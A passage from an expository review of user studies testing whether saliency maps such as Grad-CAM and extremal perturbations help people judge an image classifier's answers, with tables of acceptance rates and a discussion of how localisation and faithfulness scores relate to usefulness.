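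Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. However, they had no comparison group without maps, so part of the result may reflect a general tendency to say yes. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticises their questions for asking people to give fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, on which opinions vary widely. That criticism concerns a different family of explanations, but it could also apply to confidence ratings.

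A second task avoids both problems because it has a right answer. Participants saw Grad-CAM maps for four classes, again without names, and picked the class they thought was correct and the class they thought the network had chosen. Guessing would score 25%.

| What participants identified | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
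| The correct class | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| The network's answer | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

When the network misclassified a bird, people could tell which class it had chosen about half the time, but they identified the correct class hardly more often than by guessing. The maps may still have been faithful, because a faithful map shows the evidence for the network's answer even when that answer is wrong.

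Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared Grad-CAM with extremal perturbations, the 2019 version of the masks. They asked 320 people to accept or reject the answers of a ResNet-34. Everyone saw the photograph, the network's answer and its confidence. Some also saw one kind of map, and others saw the three training images of the predicted class that the network treated as most similar to the photograph. One group saw heatmaps from a program that marks the most prominent object without using the classifier. The table shows how often people accepted an answer for unaltered photographs. A useful aid should raise the first figure in each pair and lower the second.

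| Aid, in addition to confidence | ImageNet: right / wrong answers accepted | Dog breeds: right / wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% / 39.2% | 75.1% / 58.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% / 40.6% | 77.9% / 60.5% |
| Extremal perturbations | 86.7% / 39.7% | 79.0% / 67.5% |
| Prominent object | 83.8% / 39.6% | 71.2% / 53.8% |
| Similar training images | 89.3% / 36.7% | 79.6% / 67.0% |

Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations both made people slightly more willing to accept the network's answers, including wrong ones. The effect was largest for extremal perturbations on dog breeds, where people accepted 9 percentage points more of the wrong answers and 4 points more of the right ones. Across all the dog photographs, including some the researchers had altered to fool the network, people who saw extremal perturbations were right 56.67% of the time, compared with 61.71% for people who saw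 only the network's confidence. That difference was statistically significant, but the smaller drop with Grad-CAM, to 60.56%, was not.

The results look better for ordinary use on ImageNet, where most answers are correct. Nguyen and colleagues reweighted their results to match the usual mix of easy and hard photographs. Accepting every answer above the best confidence threshold, with no person involved, would be right 80.79% of the time. People who saw the classifier's confidence were right 84.79% of the time, and the best group with heatmaps was right 88.77% of the time.

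But this gain is not good evidence that the maps exposed mistakes, because when most answers are right, anything that makes people accept more of them raises accuracy. Even heatmaps of the most prominent object, which contain no information about the classifier, brought people at least about 6 points above the threshold rule. On dog breeds, people did worse than the threshold rule with or without heatmaps.

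The comparison may also understate how useful masks are. Participants saw a soft heatmap made from four masks, like the one used in the pointing game, but not the edited photograph or the change in score, which set a mask apart from other maps. Someone who sees that the network still outputs "husky" when only the snow is visible learns more than someone who sees the snow highlighted on a heatmap. No study here tested whether this would help people reject wrong answers.

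### Do better maps help people more?

Maps that score well in the usual tests do not reliably help people more. Nguyen and colleagues compared three measures of localisation with how often people made the right decision. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. Correlations were close to zero for Grad-CAM on dog breeds and for extremal perturbations on both sets of images. Kim and colleagues found almost no relation between how well a Grad-CAM map located the object and how confident people were in the answer. When they told participants the true class of each ImageNet photograph, people did slightly worse at picking the right map. The researchers suggest that knowing the class may lead people to favour a map that fits the named object, even when another map is a better guide.

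Faithfulness scores did not predict usefulness either. Colin and colleagues found that methods with better deletion scores were, if anything, slightly less useful to people. Faithfulness may still matter, because a deletion score is a poor measure of it, and a faithful map can be too intricate for a person to learn from. The maps helped more when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more different, but this is more a hypothesis than a rule because it is based on only three pairs of classes.

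Knowledge of machine learning may not solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test with 11 machine learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.00% of the time, and the six who used similar training images were right 76.67% of the time. The groups are too small for a firm comparison, but familiarity with Grad-CAM did not make its users good at catching errors. Knowledge of what the images show might matter more. Kim and colleagues say that an ideal study would use people such as bird experts, who could check whether the highlighted part of a bird distinguishes its species.
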